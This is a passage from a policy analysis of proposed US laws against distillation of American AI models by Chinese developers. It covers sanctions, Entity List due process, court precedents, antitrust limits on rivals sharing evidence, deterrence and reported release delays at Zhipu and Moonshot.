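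Congress can also legislate outside IEEPA. Its 2024 TikTok statute did not depend on the president's emergency powers, and the Supreme Court upheld it. A distillation law could similarly forbid American companies to give a named developer access to closed models. This penalty would be narrower than blocking sanctions, and it would match the offence by cutting off the access used for distillation.

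IAPS suggests two further penalties. The first would treat anyone officials identify as an attacker as a participant in significant trade secret theft, which would help make sanctions available under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2022 law. This would establish by declaration that extracted abilities can be trade secrets, which is a novel claim. The second would bar federal agencies from using attackers' models, except for national security and research. This ban would be simple to apply, but Chinese laboratories are unlikely to depend on sales to the American government.

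### Evidence from a competitor

The developer in Shenzhen would probably learn of the case against it from the public list. Neither bill requires officials to notify an accused party, let it reply, or meet any stated standard of proof. Neither explains how a wrongly listed party can be removed.

Most of the evidence would come from the model owners, who compete with the accused. Both bills create a channel for owners to report attacks to Commerce voluntarily and confidentially, and both require officials to consult owners who have been victims. An owner could hand over logs that implicate a customer but leave out an email in which its own sales staff approved the project. This could happen without any intent to mislead, because the security team that reports the traffic may never have seen the email.

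Commerce may not publish an owner's confidential information without the owner's permission. The rule is reasonable, but it lets the owner, who is also the accuser, decide how much of the evidence becomes public. Maldonado objects that public listings would probably rest on company disclosures that no one had independently verified, and wants Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each listing.

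A summary would help if it were specific enough to answer. The software company in Lyon could not rebut a phrase like "coordinated traffic through multiple accounts". If the summary gave the dates, the approximate number of queries, the skill they covered and the alleged wrong, the company could produce its contracts with the clients whose code it was repairing. Officials could release these details without revealing how a detector works. They could also ask an owner for the customer's complete file, including its contract and correspondence, before accepting the accusation.

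Getting off the Entity List is harder than getting on it, because the End-User Review Committee adds a party by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. A single department can therefore keep a party listed. A listed party may apply in writing for removal but cannot appeal a refusal within Commerce. OFAC has its own procedure for people who want a block lifted. It is unclear what Commerce or OFAC could do under the BLADE Act for a party that had stopped distilling, because the bill requires punishment once a finding is made and does not provide for withdrawing the finding.

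### What courts have made of thin evidence

In two 2021 cases, Chinese companies defeated poorly supported designations. That January, the Defense Department named Xiaomi a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have forced American investors to sell their shares. The department relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and on a government award to its founder, Lei Jun, that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received.

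In March Rudolph Contreras, a federal judge in Washington, suspended the designation. He held that the department had explained its decision badly and lacked substantial evidence that Xiaomi was affiliated with the Chinese military in the sense the law required. In May he granted a similar order to Luokung, a mapping-technology company, and the department agreed to drop its case against Xiaomi.

The facts about Xiaomi were mostly true, but they did not establish what the statute required. A finding of distillation could fail in the same way if officials proved that one customer sent 20,000 similar prompts but had no evidence that the customer trained a model.

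The two companies could also ask a judge to set aside an arbitrary decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. A laboratory on the Entity List could not, because most export-control decisions are exempt from that review, the obstacle Legion faced in June. It would have to argue that BIS had violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside its powers. The laboratory might do better to challenge the original finding, since the assessment and the attackers list would rest on the new statute and probably would not be exempt.

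Courts review blocking orders under IEEPA but defer heavily to the government, which may show classified evidence to the judge alone. They have also become less sceptical of the Defense Department's designations. In 2025 another judge of the same court upheld the listings of two Chinese companies, the sensor maker Hesai and the drone maker DJI, under a newer law.

Constitutional protection depends on a company's ties to the United States. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a federal appeals court reviewed a presidential order requiring a Chinese-owned American company to sell its wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The court held that the government had to give the company notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond. Alibaba might be able to rely on that decision because it does business in the United States, but the developer in Shenzhen,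 which has no American property or presence, probably could not.

### Sharing evidence between rivals

A finding would be more reliable if it rested on evidence from several model owners. If the developer in Shenzhen divided its programs among three American models, each owner would see about 6,700 prompts and would not know about those sent to the other two. Matching the bank cards and templates across the three owners' records could reveal the whole campaign.

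Antitrust law makes the owners cautious about doing this. It forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and judges usually decide what is unreasonable case by case. A Just Security article says that exchanging narrow security information, such as the signs of a fraudulent network, would probably be judged reasonable, but it predicts that company lawyers will hold back without clearer guidance. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that sharing information about cyberattacks did not normally raise antitrust concerns, and Congress wrote that assurance into law the following year. The article recommends the same two steps for distillation.

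The House distillation bill sets up a way for model owners to report to Commerce but does not address how owners share information with each other. IAPS also points out that the bill does not expressly allow Commerce to pass the reports to other departments, although the officials who decide on sanctions would need them.

On 23 July 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff and two members of the House introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act to fill part of this gap. According to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), the bill would let companies share information in good faith if their only purpose was to prevent, investigate or mitigate an AI security risk. They could also agree to delay or limit the release of a high-risk model after giving written notice. The attorney general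 could ask a court to stop anyone who abused the exemption. Google and the Law Reform Institute, the organisation of the Just Security article's author, endorsed the bill.

The exemption does not cover price-fixing or dividing up markets. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) adds that it excludes boycotts and other anticompetitive conduct unrelated to legitimate security threats. That last condition is hard to apply when owners act on a mistaken suspicion. Suppose one owner wrongly concludes that the labelling company is a distiller and warns the other two, and all three close its accounts. The exemption might well apply, because each acted for security reasons. The labelling company would then lose its whole business in a week, with no government finding to challenge.

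The owners could reduce this danger by sharing evidence rather than conclusions. If the first owner sent the others a list of stolen bank cards, they could check their own records and judge for themselves. If it sent only a customer's name marked "distiller", they would have to rely on a detector whose error rate they did not know. An antitrust exemption does not settle how much of a customer's data an owner may share under privacy law, a question IAPS wants the government to examine.

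The AI Cyber Defense Act, an October 2026 House bill sponsored by Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides, is more modest. It would have NIST, the government's standards institute, write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by parties from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Johnson reports that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing that open models depend on.

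The advantage of starting with voluntary guidance is that if NIST's first definition caught evaluation firms and labelling companies, NIST could revise it and nobody would have lost any property. But if Congress also passed a distillation bill, the government would have two definitions of much the same conduct, and an owner that followed the guidance might report traffic that did not meet the statutory test. Maldonado recommends that NIST develop standards for detecting attacks and tracing them to their source, whether or not sanctions succeed. Better tracing would improve the findings on which sanctions depend, so it would be reasonable to do that work first.

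### Would the penalties deter?

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the House bill, argues that it closes a loophole through which China gets round the chip controls. The bill would close it only if the penalties changed what developers do. A developer that thinks only of its own interest will distil if

G > p × L,

where G is the gain from the campaign, p the chance of a penalty, and L the loss the penalty would cause. If a campaign is worth $50 million to the developer and the chance of a penalty is one in two, the loss has to exceed $100 million to deter it.

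Public evidence on G is poor, as earlier disputes about the value of distillation suggest. Harrigan told Johnson that Chinese companies could stay six to twelve months behind American ones for 5 to 10% of the spending. That would make G enormous, but the figure is an estimate by a bill's sponsor. L is easier to judge. It is large for Alibaba, which sells goods and cloud services around the world, and much smaller for a laboratory that has already lost access to American chips and has little money in American banks.

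Zhipu is a rough test of whether listing deters distillation, because it had been on the Entity List for more than a year before the campaign that Anthropic attributes to it. It was listed for military work, so it was not ignoring a warning about distillation. But a listed company has already lost the access that listing takes away, so the listing gives it no reason to stop distilling unless good behaviour can get it removed. A workable removal procedure is therefore as important to deterrence as to fairness.

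Blocking would raise L considerably, but much of the burden would fall on Americans. According to an article in Just Security, a listing would impose screening duties on cloud companies, API resellers and platforms that host models. Blocking would also disrupt payments, hosting and licences, and would create legal risk for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. The article recommends allowing time to wind down contracts and issuing general licences, which permit specified kinds of dealing without individual applications. These exceptions would protect American customers but would also let the laboratory keep some of its business.

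Penalties against named companies also do little about abilities that have already spread. Just Security cites an analysis of the Chinese AI industry in which the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology argues that laboratories acquire extracted abilities through one another's published methods and open weights. A laboratory in Hangzhou could train on a model published by Moonshot without querying an American model, and so without carrying out an attack. Officials would be unable to trace Moonshot's extracted abilities to that laboratory's model.

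China could also retaliate. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed parties, a rule similar to the ownership provisions in the distillation bills. The following month Beijing announced broad controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. The two governments then agreed to suspend both measures for a year. Other disputes contributed to that exchange, but it suggests that a president might hesitate to list Alibaba and all its subsidiaries over distillation, and might want the discretion that the House bill provides.

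### Delays in November 2026

The most recent evidence on deterrence concerns measures that do not depend on either bill. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story of 26 November, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts to prevent distillation had slowed Chinese developers. It adds that the November rule on renting American chips abroad could cause further delays. Reuters attributes most of the details to unnamed sources.

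| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Zhipu had not released its GLM-5.5 model by 26 November | Publicly observable |
| Zhipu had planned to release it that month | Two unnamed people |
| Safeguards against distillation caused part of the delay | One unnamed person |
| The chip rule could push the release into 2027 | One unnamed person's forecast |
| Safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work | One unnamed person |
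| Moonshot's major releases could come a year or more apart | Unnamed people, and only if it lost all computing abroad |

KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German report on the same events, likewise warns that all the information comes from insiders. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters. People inside a late project may prefer to blame American restrictions rather than their own engineering, and GLM-5.5's size was an ordinary reason for delay. It has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the base model for GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released that week.

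The chip rule had been in force for only a week, so it can explain very little of a delay that had already happened. The sources' claims about chips are mostly predictions, while their claims about safeguards concern work already under way. The safeguard claims are more credible because people at two rival companies described the same problem. If those claims are right, distillation was valuable enough that losing it disrupted a release schedule, though the report does not separate the weeks lost to safeguards from other delays.

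Moonshot reportedly began distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters. If the account is accurate, safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic shifted some of the distillation to Google and Meta, which is a good argument for letting all four companies share evidence.

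Both laboratories were also reducing their dependence on American chips, or at least on their existing suppliers. Constantin reports that Moonshot was trying to rent more capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. The European capacity would still fall under the November rule if it used enough American chips. Zhipu had partly switched on its own data centre running on Chinese chips, and each additional one would reduce the harm from a ban on American chips.
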